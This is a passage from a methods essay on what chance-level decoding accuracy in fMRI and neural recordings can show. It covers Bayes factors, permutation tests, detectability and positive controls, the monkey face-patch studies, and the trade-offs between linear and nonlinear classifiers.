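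*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examines 15 results that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology treated as null and tried to replicate. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues object that anyone can pass this test by running a very small study. When they required both studies to pass an equivalence test with a generous margin, only four pairs succeeded, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

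In one of these pairs, both studies estimated large effects but had too few samples for the results to be significant, so the repeat left the original uncertainty unresolved. The replications were large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the originally estimated effect, but showing that an effect is absent usually takes more data than detecting one.

The main weakness of an equivalence test is that its result depends on the chosen margin. To get back to 11 successes, Pawel and colleagues would have needed a margin more than twice as large as the conventional threshold for a large effect. They recommend that people who know the subject set the margin before collecting data. This is difficult in decoding, because a margin of 5 points may correspond to a tiny difference in brain activity under one analysis and a substantial one under another.

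### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor applies the law of likelihood to the exact result instead of the label "significant" or "not significant". BF01 is the probability of the data if accuracy is at chance divided by their probability if accuracy is above chance. By a common convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence that accuracy is at chance, a value below 1/3 is moderate evidence that it is above chance, and values in between are inconclusive. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* uses these cut-offs but also reports the values.

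Two of the experiments simulated by Keysers and colleagues show that non-significant results can have quite different Bayes factors. In each, a drug silenced part of the brain in half of 40 rats, and the outcome was how long the rats froze when they heard a tone. Neither experiment found a significant effect of the drug. In the first, the drug had no effect on freezing, and the data were 4.5 times more probable without an effect than with one. In the second, the drug had a small effect, and the data were about equally probable either way.

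However, "above chance" could mean an accuracy of 51% or 99%, and these would produce very different data. To calculate a Bayes factor, the researcher has to specify how probable each accuracy would be if the information were there, and then average the probability of the data across those accuracies. The table gives BF01 for two non-significant results under four assumptions about how probable each accuracy is.

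| Accuracy assumed if the information is there | BF01 with 50 of 100 right | BF01 with 54 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 55% | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| Exactly 60% | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Exactly 70% | about 6,100 | about 210 |
| Anything from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | 8.0 | 3.7 |

The same 54 correct answers are slight evidence for information if one expects an accuracy of 55%, and overwhelming evidence for chance if one expects 70%. The bottom row is more troubling because its assumption looks neutral. A score of 54 is very close to what a true accuracy of 55% would produce, yet the Bayes factor favours chance by 3.7 to 1. This is because most accuracies between 50% and 100% are much too high to fit the data, and including them lowers the average likelihood.

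*Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* shows that, under the default assumptions built into statistical software, an analysis can favour the null hypothesis when the data are consistent with medium or even large effects. The research-methods blog Data Colada likewise warns that a Bayes factor that "supports the null" may make uninformative data look informative.

Defenders reply that the choice of default matters less than people think. Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated* points out that removing the most extreme half of the assumed effects can at most double the evidence against the null hypothesis, because the probability of each remaining effect doubles. That is correct, but a factor of two can matter. If the bottom row of the table covered only accuracies from 50% to 75%, the 3.7 would become 1.9 and the result would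 be inconclusive.

Removing the smallest effects has no such limit. *Rapid visual engagement in neural processing of detailed touch interactions*, a recent decoding study, excluded effects smaller than half a standard deviation as too small to be relevant. If accuracies varied between participants with a standard deviation of 4 points, for example, this would exclude average accuracies between 50% and 52%. The default prior puts about 39% of its probability in the excluded range, and when the observed accuracy is near chance, the effects in that range fit the data best. A Bayes factor favoring chance then means that chance fits the data better than an effect of at least half a standard deviation does. This is a reasonable test, and the paper is open about it, but it does not test whether there is any information at all.

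Researchers also have to decide whether to allow for effects in both directions. *Decoding Remapped Spatial Information in the Peri-Saccadic Period* allowed for accuracies below chance as well as above it when decoding spatial information around the time of an eye movement. Keysers and colleagues recommend a one-sided alternative when the hypothesis has a direction, partly because a two-sided one makes evidence for the null hypothesis hard to obtain. With eight participants, the highest BF01 the two-sided default can give is 2.97, just short of 3, and that requires an average exactly at chance.

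Decoding gives a further reason to prefer the one-sided version. Measured accuracies often fall below 50% by luck, but *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2015) argues that true accuracy, used as a measure of information, cannot, since an area can hold no less than zero information. So a group's true average is at chance only if every member's true accuracy is. A significant average shows only that some people's activity carries the information. A group whose measured average looks like chance could easily include a few people with decodable activity.

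Bayes factors are still useful for null results. Readers can judge the result if the researcher states the expected accuracy and shows how the Bayes factor changes under other assumptions, but not if the researcher reports only that "the Bayes factor supported the null".

### When trials are not independent

The calculations above treat each trial as an independent coin flip. Real decoding experiments break this assumption. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013) showed this in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* by decoding simulated fMRI signals that contained only noise. Blocks of two conditions alternated every 32 seconds, and the simulated signal changed as slowly as a real one. When they randomly assigned individual time points to the training and test sets, accuracy was well above 50%, because neighbouring time points had similar signals and usually the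 same label.

Keeping whole blocks together brought the typical accuracy back to 50%, but individual experiments still varied widely, and accuracies between 60% and 70% were not unusual. Standard tests misjudged this variation because cross-validation reuses most of the training data from one round to the next. The rounds are therefore not independent, and their results do not follow the binomial distribution that describes coin flips. When Schreiber and Krekelberg treated 15 test rounds as 15 coin flips, none of 1,000 simulated experiments came out significant, although a correct test would have found about 5% of them significant. When they repeated the cross-validation ten times and counted 150 flips, 16% came out significant.

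A permutation test doesn't assume any particular distribution. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and reruns the whole analysis to see how accurate the classifier is when the labels mean nothing. The real accuracy is significant if it exceeds 95% of the accuracies from shuffled labels. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, for example, reports a decoding analysis with 1,000 such shuffles. The shuffling has to follow the structure of the experiment. In the simulations, shuffling individual time points produced too many false positives, while shuffling whole blocks produced the correct rate of 5%.

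Researchers usually discuss these problems because of false positives, but they also affect null results. A test that is too strict, like the one with 15 coin flips, will miss real information more often than a correct one. The number of images in an fMRI experiment can also greatly overstate the amount of evidence. If 1,000 images were worth only 100 independent trials, the ratio of 14 to 1 would fall to 1.3 to 1. A permutation test corrects the rate of false positives but doesn't measure how much power is left. Researchers can estimate power by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the data and counting how often the analysis detects it.

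Accuracy may not be the best measure to test. Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared accuracy with statistics that directly measure the difference between two sets of patterns, and found that tests of accuracy were less likely to detect a difference. The possible causes he examines include inefficient use of the data and the fact that accuracy changes in steps. Accuracy counts a trial that falls just on the right side of the classifier's boundary the same as one that falls far beyond it. A test of accuracy can therefore give a null result when another test could detect a difference in the same recordings.

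### From chance accuracy to absent content

A large experiment with sound statistics can still yield chance accuracy when the representation is present, because having enough data is only one of four conditions for successful decoding. The experimenter must also look in the right place and use a measurement and a classifier that suit the content. If any of these three is wrong, accuracy stays at chance however many trials the experimenter collects.

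A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the detectability of the content, meaning the probability that, if it is present, it is in a place and form that the recording and classifier could reveal given enough data. Let B be the ratio by which the data favour chance accuracy over above-chance accuracy, such as the 14 to 1 from the example. There are three cases to consider:

- The content is absent. Accuracy is at chance, and the data have some probability P0.
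- The content is present and detectable. Accuracy is above chance, and the data have a lower probability P1, so that B = P0 / P1.
- The content is present but undetectable. Accuracy is at chance, and the data have probability P0 again.

If the content is present, it is detectable with probability q and undetectable with probability 1 − q, so the overall probability of the data is qP1 + (1 − q)P0. The ratio favouring absence over presence is P0 divided by this sum. Dividing the top and bottom by P1 gives:

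**ratio favouring absence = B / (q + (1 − q)B)**

If q is 1, the ratio is B, and evidence for chance is equally strong evidence for absence. If q is 0, the ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence for either presence or absence. For values of q between 0 and 1, the ratio approaches 1 / (1 − q) as B grows but never exceeds it.

| Detectability (q) | Ratio after a null with 100 trials (B = 1.3) | Ratio after a null with 1,000 trials (B = 14) | Limit with unlimited data |
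|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.3 | 12 | 100 |

With a detectability of 0.5, the 14 to 1 ratio shrinks to about 1.9 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should now think the content is about 65% likely to be absent. Another million trials would raise this only to 67%. They could rule out above-chance accuracy more firmly, but accuracy would also be at chance if the content were present and the method could not detect it.

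For the same reason, repeating an experiment with the same method cannot get past the limit, because the repeat will miss any content the method cannot detect. Adding a different method can get past it. If two methods each have a detectability of 0.5 and their misses are unrelated, both would miss a content only a quarter of the time, and the limit would rise from 2 to 4. The limit will rise less if both methods rely on the same scanner or the same kind of classifier.

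The value of q also depends on the claim. Electrodes in one small part of the prefrontal cortex might have a good chance of detecting a content held in that part, but a poor chance of detecting one held anywhere in the brain. The same null result could then be decent evidence that the content is absent from that part and almost no evidence that it is absent from the brain.

The model is an illustration, and its simplifications matter. It treats a content as either detectable or not, but a measurement may blur a difference until the achievable accuracy is 50.5%. Such a content is detectable in principle but would need an enormous experiment, so there is no sharp line between poor detectability and low power. The model also assumes that accuracy is exactly at chance when the content is absent, and that B was calculated for the accuracy a detectable content would produce. If a researcher assumed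 70% and the true accuracy was 55%, B would be far too high. Nobody knows q exactly, so the formula is most useful for working backwards. A researcher who says that a null result makes absence ten times more likely than presence must be assuming a detectability of more than 0.9, and readers can ask what justifies that assumption.

### Positive controls

The best way to judge how much a failed decoding attempt counts against presence is to use positive controls, which test the same method on content that researchers already know is present. If the method regularly misses such content, its failure to find other content is only weak evidence that the content is absent.

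Positive controls are standard practice in much of science. *Study inception, planning, and ethics*, part of a guide to good practice in neuroimaging, describes them as analyses of strong, well-understood effects. Some journals require them before a study can be interpreted. In a Registered Report, reviewers approve an experiment's plan before seeing any results. *Registered Reports Guidelines* then asks them to check whether the data could test the hypothesis by passing conditions such as positive controls.

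Researchers can roughly estimate q from controls, in which they test the method on contents known to be present. If they initially treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely and the method detects all n contents, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it would detect the next one. One successful control gives 2/3, which limits the ratio favouring absence to 3. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, for a limit of 12. Many studies have only one control, which supports only a modest conclusion.

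Even these numbers are right only if the content in question is no harder to detect than the controls, which is often doubtful. Kamitani and Tong's null result for orientation in MT+ had a positive control in V1 and V2, but none that tested whether their voxels could pick up differences within MT+. In the motion example from Ritchie and colleagues, decoding worked better in V1 than in MT+, so using V1 as the control would have overestimated detectability in MT+. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations, accuracy rose with correlations across voxels and across time, so two areas can differ in accuracy because of signal properties unrelated to how much information the neurons carry.

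A better control for orientation in MT+ would be another content that single-neuron recordings have already found there, in neurons arranged on a similar scale. Such controls are hard to find in the human brain because researchers seldom know independently what an area contains. In an artificial network, they can plant a concept themselves. Strong effects are easier to find but less informative. Decoding whether someone's eyes are open or closed would succeed in almost any visual area, so success would barely change the estimate of q for orientation.

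## Information lost in the measurement

Even with plenty of trials, fMRI can miss a difference between neurons' responses, because each voxel adds together the activity of thousands of them.

### How opposite preferences cancel

Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons that respond to the tilt of a grating. Each fires 20 impulses per second at the tilt it prefers and 10 at the other, so a long enough recording from any one of them would reveal the tilt. But suppose the scanner's signal depends only on their total firing rate.

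| Neurons preferring left / right | Total when left is shown | Total when right is shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 550 / 450 | 15,500 | 14,500 | 1,000 |
| 500 / 500 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

If the neurons are split equally, the two tilts produce the same total, and no number of trials will help a classifier that uses only this voxel. A split of 55 to 45 leaves a tenth of the difference that the voxel would show if all its neurons agreed. In general, if a fraction p of the neurons prefer left, the fraction of the difference that remains is 2p − 1.

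Real neurons are rarely balanced so exactly. If a coin flip decided the preference of each of N neurons, the surviving share would typically be around 1/√N. For a voxel containing 40,000 neurons, that is 0.5%. If the same neurons came in clumps of 400 that shared a preference, the voxel would hold 100 clumps, and the surviving share would typically be around 1/√100, or 10%. The neurons carry the same information in both cases, but the difference the scanner measures is typically about 20 times as large when they are clumped.

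A classifier can make up for some of the loss by combining many voxels that each have a small bias, which is how the uneven-sampling account explains orientation decoding in V1. How well this works depends on how much noise the voxels share.

The toy voxel simplifies the biology, because blood oxygenation reflects the signals neurons receive as well as the impulses they send. Still, there is direct evidence that fMRI blurs neural activity roughly as the example assumes. Issa (2013) compared fMRI with electrode recordings in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, of the same two macaques. The fMRI maps matched the neural maps quite well once the neural maps were spatially smoothed, but missed finer structure that the electrodes had found.

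### Viewpoint and identity in the monkey's face patches

Researchers can test whether this blurring can hide information from a decoder only if they know independently that the neurons carry it. They can do this in the macaque's face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe where most neurons fire more to faces than to other objects. The patches lie in similar places across monkeys.

In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) applied MVPA to both fMRI and single-neuron recordings from the macaque face patches. The monkeys looked at photographs of five men, each seen from five angles. According to the science blogger Neuroskeptic's summary, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, the researchers recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, with one monkey in both groups.

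fMRI decoding recovered viewpoint in all the face patches, in agreement with recordings from the neurons. It did not recover identity, although neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain represented it very strongly. The contrast was sharpest in a patch called AL, where neurons represent both viewpoint and identity but only viewpoint could be decoded from the scans.

*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) describes an earlier, smaller version of the experiment. It used photographs of four men from five angles, so chance was 25% for identity and 20% for viewpoint. The neural data came from 68 neurons in two middle patches (ML and MF), 105 in AL, and 159 in AM, the patch furthest forward. Tsao and Freiwald had recorded these neurons a few at a time over about four years, and Dubois pooled them as if they had been recorded simultaneously. A linear classifier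 given the 159 AM neurons identified the men almost perfectly.

Dubois used the same kind of classifier on fMRI data from two other monkeys. The conditions were better than in most human experiments, with voxels only 1 mm wide and an injected contrast agent that roughly triples the signal-to-noise ratio. Viewpoint decoding succeeded in every patch in both animals. Classifiers trained on AL's neurons and on its voxels both tended to confuse a left profile with a right one, which suggests that the fMRI classifier was using a real organisation of the neurons. But the classifiers still could not detect identity in AM, even with larger and smaller patches and different ways of selecting voxels.

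### Why identity disappeared

Dubois considered several reasons for the failure, including noise. The fMRI signal tends to be noisier towards the front of the temporal lobe, where identity is represented most strongly. However, the signal in one monkey's AM was about as clean as the signal in the other monkey's ML/MF and AL, where viewpoint decoding had worked. Noise also cannot easily explain the failure to decode identity in AL, because viewpoint was decoded from the same scans.

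Dubois measured how unevenly the responses were spread across neurons and found that identity was represented no more sparsely than viewpoint, and in AL slightly less sparsely. This counts against the possibility that too few neurons responded to each man to change the blood supply.

The remaining candidate explanation was spatial arrangement. Dubois compared the preferences of neurons recorded within 1 mm of each other. In AL, neighbouring neurons tended to prefer the same viewpoint, but their identity preferences were no more alike than expected by chance. A voxel there would therefore be clumped for viewpoint but randomly mixed for identity. Dubois and colleagues also gave weak clustering as their explanation in the published article.

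*Intelligent Information Loss* (2015), a separate analysis of recordings from the face patches, supports the same conclusion. It reports that the information lay in the pattern of activity across neurons, with relatively little in their total activity. A measurement that only added up the activity of the neurons in a patch would therefore lose most of the information.

Clustering explains the decoding results in AL better than those in AM. In the smaller experiment, AM's neurons were only weakly clustered by both viewpoint and identity, yet viewpoint could be decoded there. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a larger difference between the responses to different viewpoints. The evidence that clustering affects decoding is also correlational, because experimenters cannot rearrange a monkey's neurons and repeat the scan.

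The fMRI dataset was also modest. In the smaller experiment, each monkey saw each photograph in five blocks, or 100 blocks in all. If the blocks were independent, a true accuracy of 30% for identity would have produced a significant result less than a third of the time. The scans may therefore still have contained some trace of identity. But the failure to decode it shows that information sufficient for near-perfect decoding from 159 neurons can become too weak for a reasonable fMRI experiment to find.

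Because the neurons and the scans mostly came from different animals, Dubois also analysed 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, using photographs of 16 familiar people. These neurons carried information about both identity and viewpoint. The accuracy for identity was much lower than with 159 neurons, but the result makes it unlikely that the scanned animals lacked the information.

The neural classifier was trained and tested on repeated presentations of the same photographs, so it could have used accidental features of the pictures. One man's photographs, for example, were noticeably brighter than the rest. Some of the apparent identity information in the middle patches and AL probably came from such features. They would also make identity easier to decode from fMRI, but fMRI decoding in AM still failed.

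The experiment shows that a null result can be misleading even when a closely matched positive control succeeds. In AL, viewpoint was decoded from the same patch and scans, with the same classifier, that gave the misleading null result for identity. That is about as close a match as a human study could achieve. To judge whether a control is relevant, a researcher also needs to know whether the two contents have a similar spatial arrangement, which fMRI alone seldom reveals.

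### An attempt to avoid the cancellation

In principle, fMRI adaptation can detect two mixed populations of neurons without separating them in space, because neurons respond less when the same stimulus is repeated. In the toy voxel with an equal split, repeatedly showing left-tilted gratings would weaken the response of the neurons that prefer left. Switching to right-tilted gratings would then activate neurons that had not adapted, and the voxel's signal would rise even though the two tilts normally produce the same total.

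Dubois tried this in the two scanned monkeys, using blocks in which the identity, the viewpoint, both or neither changed. If neurons in a patch distinguished the men, blocks showing different men should have produced a stronger signal than blocks repeating one man. Neither identity nor viewpoint produced a consistent pattern across the two animals.

The adaptation experiment clearly missed viewpoint information, since MVPA had found it in the same monkeys. Dubois suspected that the experiment had too little power and noted that it did not control the animals' attention, which strongly affects fMRI signals. Adding a second method with a different weakness can raise the overall chance of detecting a content, but only if that method works well enough to have detected something.

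### Animals in the human amygdala

Comparisons are harder in humans because researchers can record single neurons only in patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, usually epilepsy. In these patients, neurons in the right amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, respond more strongly to pictures of animals than to pictures of people or landmarks.

Dubois looked for the same preference with fMRI in healthy volunteers. With one set of pictures, a small cluster of voxels in the right amygdala responded more to animals, but a second group of volunteers showed this only at a more lenient threshold. The cluster did not appear with the pictures from the patient study. MVPA gave no significant result in the amygdala either, although it decoded the category almost perfectly from visual areas on the underside of the brain.

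The scanner did show a strong amygdala response to faces, which was not apparent in the patients' neurons. This difference could have arisen if fMRI was detecting input to the amygdala more than the output of its neurons, but voltage recordings from the patients, which also reflect input, did not support that explanation. Since the patients and the volunteers were different people, the comparison is less conclusive than the one in monkeys. But it illustrates how little a researcher can learn about a method's sensitivity in the amygdala from a near-perfect result in visual cortex.

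### Famous faces in the fusiform face area

Other null results have been overturned without electrodes. Early MVPA studies, for example, found no evidence that activity in the fusiform face area (FFA) distinguishes one person from another. Three later studies found such evidence with unfamiliar faces, and *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (Axelrod and Yovel, 2015) then found it with famous ones.

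Axelrod and Yovel analysed data from 17 people who had viewed eight photographs each of the Israeli politicians Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. They used the 20 most face-selective voxels in each region. The average response of the right FFA did not differ reliably between the two men, but the pattern of responses across its voxels did, and decoding was above 50% in 15 of the 16 people in whom they could locate the region. About three and a half years later, five participants returned to view pictures of Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Pitt. Decoding accuracy in the right FFA averaged about 60% and was above 50% in all five.

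Axelrod and Yovel's study differed from the earlier failed studies in several ways. They scanned at high resolution, and they chose familiar faces because people tell these apart more easily and may represent them more consistently across photographs. Their pictures also stayed within about 10 degrees of a frontal view. One of the failed studies had tested whether decoding carried over between widely different angles, which is harder, so success with near-frontal photographs does not contradict its result. They didn't vary these choices one at a time, so it isn't known which mattered most.

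Decoding in the right FFA was not significant with 10 voxels (p = 0.08), but it was significant with 20, 30, 40 or 50 voxels from the same scans. A team that had chosen 10 voxels in advance could have reported another null result for the FFA.

In the same paper, Axelrod and Yovel could not decode identity from a face-selective area in the anterior temporal lobe, which may be the human counterpart of the monkey's AM. This part of the brain is hard to scan because nearby tissue distorts the magnetic field. Axelrod and Yovel used a scanning method designed to reduce the problem, but acknowledged that the signal might still have been too weak. Their scans also left out the more anterior tissue where most earlier studies had found identity information.

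The researchers who could not decode identity from the human anterior area declined to conclude that the information is absent, and the monkey results strongly support that caution. In monkey area AM, fMRI could not detect identity even with 1 mm voxels and a contrast agent, although the neurons carried it almost perfectly. A null result in AM's likely human counterpart, measured with larger voxels and no contrast agent, is therefore close to what one would expect whether or not the information is there.

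### Null results in prefrontal cortex

If the arrangement of neurons and signal quality vary across the brain, some regions should be harder to decode from than others. *Just above chance* (Bhandari, Gagne and Badre, 2018) combined published fMRI decoding results to see whether the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobe, is one of these harder regions. Typical accuracy was 55.4% for PFC, 66.6% for occipital cortex and 71.0% for temporal cortex.

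These percentages are classification accuracies for a choice between two options, where guessing would give 50%. They describe how well classifiers have done with the contents, scanners and analyses that the published studies happened to use. They do not measure how much information each region's neurons carry, and they are not the proportion of studies that succeeded.

They are still useful for judging a failure. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 independent trials in each region, and the content, if present, would allow decoding at the accuracy typical of that region. As before, a significant result requires at least 59 correct answers.

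| Region | Assumed accuracy if the content is present | Probability of a significant result | Ratio by which a null result favours chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 55.4% | 27% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Occipital | 66.6% | about 95% | 21 to 1 |
| Temporal | 71.0% | over 99% | about 250 to 1 |

The same null result is fairly strong evidence against above-chance accuracy in occipital cortex but almost no evidence against it in PFC. The PFC experiment would need roughly 950 trials to have the same power as the occipital one. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a content is represented in visual cortex but not in PFC merely because the visual cortex classifier succeeded and the PFC classifier failed.

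The typical accuracies are only a rough guide to any particular content, because some contents are much easier to decode than others. They may also be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published. That would affect PFC most, since a small overestimate makes a large difference when the true accuracy is close to chance. And we can't infer anything from even a ratio of 250 to 1 about contents like identity in AL, because they may have no effect on the voxels that a classifier could find.

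The gap between regions has several possible causes. PFC neurons with similar preferences may be less clustered, and many respond to combinations of features, which can make any single feature harder to isolate. Some of the gap may also reflect what researchers have tested. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* argues that memory studies often find remembered content in visual cortex because they ask people to remember visual details. Decoding studies that mostly test visual contents would put PFC at a similar disadvantage.

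Recent experiments have tried to overcome the weak prefrontal signal by collecting far more data from each person. In one experiment, 20 people learned two categorisation tasks and then performed about 2,000 trials of each in the scanner over ten days. The experimenters also pooled voxels from five neighbouring areas in each hemisphere because prefrontal decoding is difficult. With this much data, they could decode many of the features that mattered for the tasks from the left lateral PFC.

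Detailed maps of individual brains show PFC densely tiled with small patches linked in chains, an arrangement largely missing from primary sensory and motor areas. If neighbouring patches have different functions, a region defined by averaging many people's brains will mix them, and the mixture will differ from person to person. Locating the patches in each person first, as researchers already do with face areas, could also make prefrontal decoding more sensitive. It would not recover content whose neurons are evenly mixed within a patch, as the neurons for identity seem to be in AL.

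## How the choice of classifier affects success and failure

A classifier can miss a difference between two contents even when the recording preserves it, because every classifier can use only certain kinds of difference. Researchers choose how wide that range is, and a wider range makes failures more informative and successes less so. A classifier limited to weighted sums can use few kinds of difference, so its success reveals something about the form in which the activity carries the content. If it fails, the content may still be there in another form. Fewer such alternatives remain when a very flexible classifier fails, but its success shows only that the content can be worked out from the activity, perhaps by a computation that the brain never performs.

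### Four patterns that a weighted sum cannot separate

Suppose two neurons each fire at either 10 or 20 impulses per second, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Their rates match when a left-tilted grating appears and differ when a right-tilted one appears. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

| Tilt | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | (A − 15) × (B − 15) |
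|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 10 | 10 | 20 | +25 |
| left | 20 | 20 | 40 | +25 |
| right | 10 | 20 | 30 | −25 |
| right | 20 | 10 | 30 | −25 |

A nonlinear classifier that multiplies the two neurons' deviations from 15, as in the last column, is correct 100% of the time. No weighted sum can match it, because with any weights the two left patterns' scores add up to the same total as the two right patterns' scores. If both left patterns scored above a threshold, at least one right pattern would too.

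Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier that Haynes and Rees used, sets its weights from the difference between the average patterns. Here both tilts have the same average, 15 for each neuron, so the weights are zero and the classifier can only guess. It scores 50%. (A cutoff of 35 on A + B would get three of the four patterns right, so a linear classifier trained by another rule might beat chance.)

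*Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) describes another difference that linear classifiers miss. Two stimuli may evoke the same average pattern, while the responses to one vary more from trial to trial. A nonlinear classifier could use the distance from that average to tell them apart.

### What a strong enough decoder could find in the retina

One might conclude that researchers should always use the most flexible classifier available. The problem with this is easiest to see in the retina, and it follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of stages, each of which depends on the original only through the stage before it. The theorem states that no stage can then carry more information about the original than the previous one did. For an image that reaches the cortex through the retina:

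**I(image; cortex) ≤ I(image; retina)**

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

If a classifier can tell cats from dogs with 95% accuracy using activity late in the visual system, a decoder with access to the whole retina could match that accuracy by simulating the stages in between, including their noise, and then applying the same classifier. Any information about the image in later visual areas must therefore have been in the retina, and a strong enough decoder could find object category there.

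Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that decoding an object's identity from the retina would not mean the retina recognises objects. An unlimited decoder would succeed at every stage that passes the information on, so its success could not show where the brain works out what the object is. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sophisticated models can already decode object category from early visual areas.

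An unlimited decoder's failure would be far more informative than its success. If it could extract no information about an image from the whole retina, no later area could have received any through the eyes. But this applies only to information that passes through the recorded stage at the time of recording. In a memory experiment, the picture has usually left the screen before the experimenter tries to decode it, so the prefrontal cortex could still hold information about it that no decoder could extract from the retina's current activity.

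### Why flexible classifiers need more data

Every practical classifier has to make some assumptions about how patterns of neural activity relate to each other, though flexible classifiers make fewer. Suppose an experimenter records 20 neurons, each either quiet or active, which gives about a million possible patterns. A classifier without any such assumptions would have to learn the label of each pattern separately. If all the patterns were equally common, 1,000 training trials would cover less than 0.1% of them, so the classifier would have to guess on almost every test trial, even if the pattern completely determined the content.

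In the earlier model, more flexibility raises detectability (q) but can lower power. Suppose a linear classifier has a detectability of 0.5. A null result that favours chance accuracy by 14 to 1 then favours absence by only 1.9 to 1. With the same power, a flexible classifier with a detectability of 0.9 would raise this to 6.1 to 1. But if it had too little data and its null result favoured chance by only 1.3 to 1, that result would favour absence by at most 1.3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the linear classifier's null result.

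Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, recommend estimating how many training examples a type of classifier needs, which they argue is vital for telling whether a model failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because the dataset was too small. To make the estimate, a researcher trains the classifier on larger and larger portions of the data and plots its accuracy on test trials. A curve that stays at chance might still have risen with more data, so it helps to plot a second curve for a positive control.

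Nonlinear models do not always outperform linear ones on fMRI data. Ivanova and colleagues describe mixed results from studies that predict people's traits from correlations between brain regions. Some found a marked advantage for nonlinear models, while others found none even with several thousand brain images. In another study they cite, linear models best described how activity in different regions is related at rest. One possible explanation is that fMRI averages over so much tissue and time that nonlinear relations disappear from the signal, leaving none for a nonlinear classifier to detect.

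### Linear classifiers as a model of the brain's own reading

Most brain decoding studies use linear classifiers, partly because they need less data and partly because a single neuron could compute the weighted sum that a linear classifier uses.

Ritchie and colleagues quote two warnings about nonlinear classifiers. Kamitani and Tong cautioned in 2005 that the results of nonlinear methods may reflect the tuning of the classifier instead of the tuning of units in the brain. Naselaris and colleagues later wrote that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could in theory decode almost any feature from a region, whether or not the region represents it explicitly. For example, such a classifier might recognise faces from V1 activity by itself combining edges into shapes and shapes into faces.

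These are good reasons to distrust a nonlinear classifier's success, but much weaker reasons to conclude from a linear classifier's failure that the brain can't read out the information either. A linear classifier is a poor model of any real receiver in the brain, often because it has access to more signals. A neuron in V2 receives signals from only a small part of V1, as de-Wit and colleagues point out, whereas fMRI decoders often use voxels from all of V1. With EEG or MEG, a decoder may combine signals from the whole brain, which no single region receives.

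A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, may also miss contents that a single neuron can extract. Neurons receive most of their input on branches called dendrites, where many of the computations are nonlinear.

The brain also has more than one stage of processing. In the exclusive-or example, suppose a third neuron, C, receives input from A and B, and fires at 20 impulses per second when both fire at 20, and at 10 otherwise. The weighted sum A + B − 2C is then 0 for both left patterns and 10 for both right ones, so a neuron that receives all three signals can separate the tilts perfectly. A linear classifier restricted to A and B would give a null result, because no weighted sum of those two signals separates the tilts, even though the brain could read the tilt one step later.

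In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues accept that simple codes are useful because they are easy to read. They expect that the brain may use linear codes for some features, especially those that matter for survival. But they point out that the brain is itself a deep network that can approximate codes of any complexity, and conclude that researchers have to find out by experiment how complex its codes are.

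One way to test a proposed code is to compare it with people's mistakes. If a grating is tilted by 30 degrees and a person reports 25, the correct model of the code should often decode 25 from the brain activity too. If it decodes 30, the error must have arisen at a later stage. In one experiment, a deep neural network given V1 activity from monkeys could predict how they would classify a grating's orientation, even across repeated presentations of the same stimulus. This links variation in V1 to the monkeys' choices, but it doesn't establish that their brains read V1 in the way the network did.

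### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex (PFC) behave somewhat like neuron C. They respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object in a particular task, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The selectivity is nonlinear when the response to a combination differs from the sum of the effects of its parts.

A 2013 analysis of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys shows how this affects decoding. The monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. The first object came from a set of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. The monkeys then did either a recognition task or a recall task, so there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron responded to one object when it came first, but more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to two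 of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

Linear classifiers could decode the task, the first object and the second object with peak accuracies close to 100%. The researchers then added noise that made each neuron's average response the same in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Comparing average responses one neuron at a time would then have revealed nothing about the task. A linear classifier given the whole population could still decode the task, and its accuracy increased with the number of objects the monkeys had to remember.

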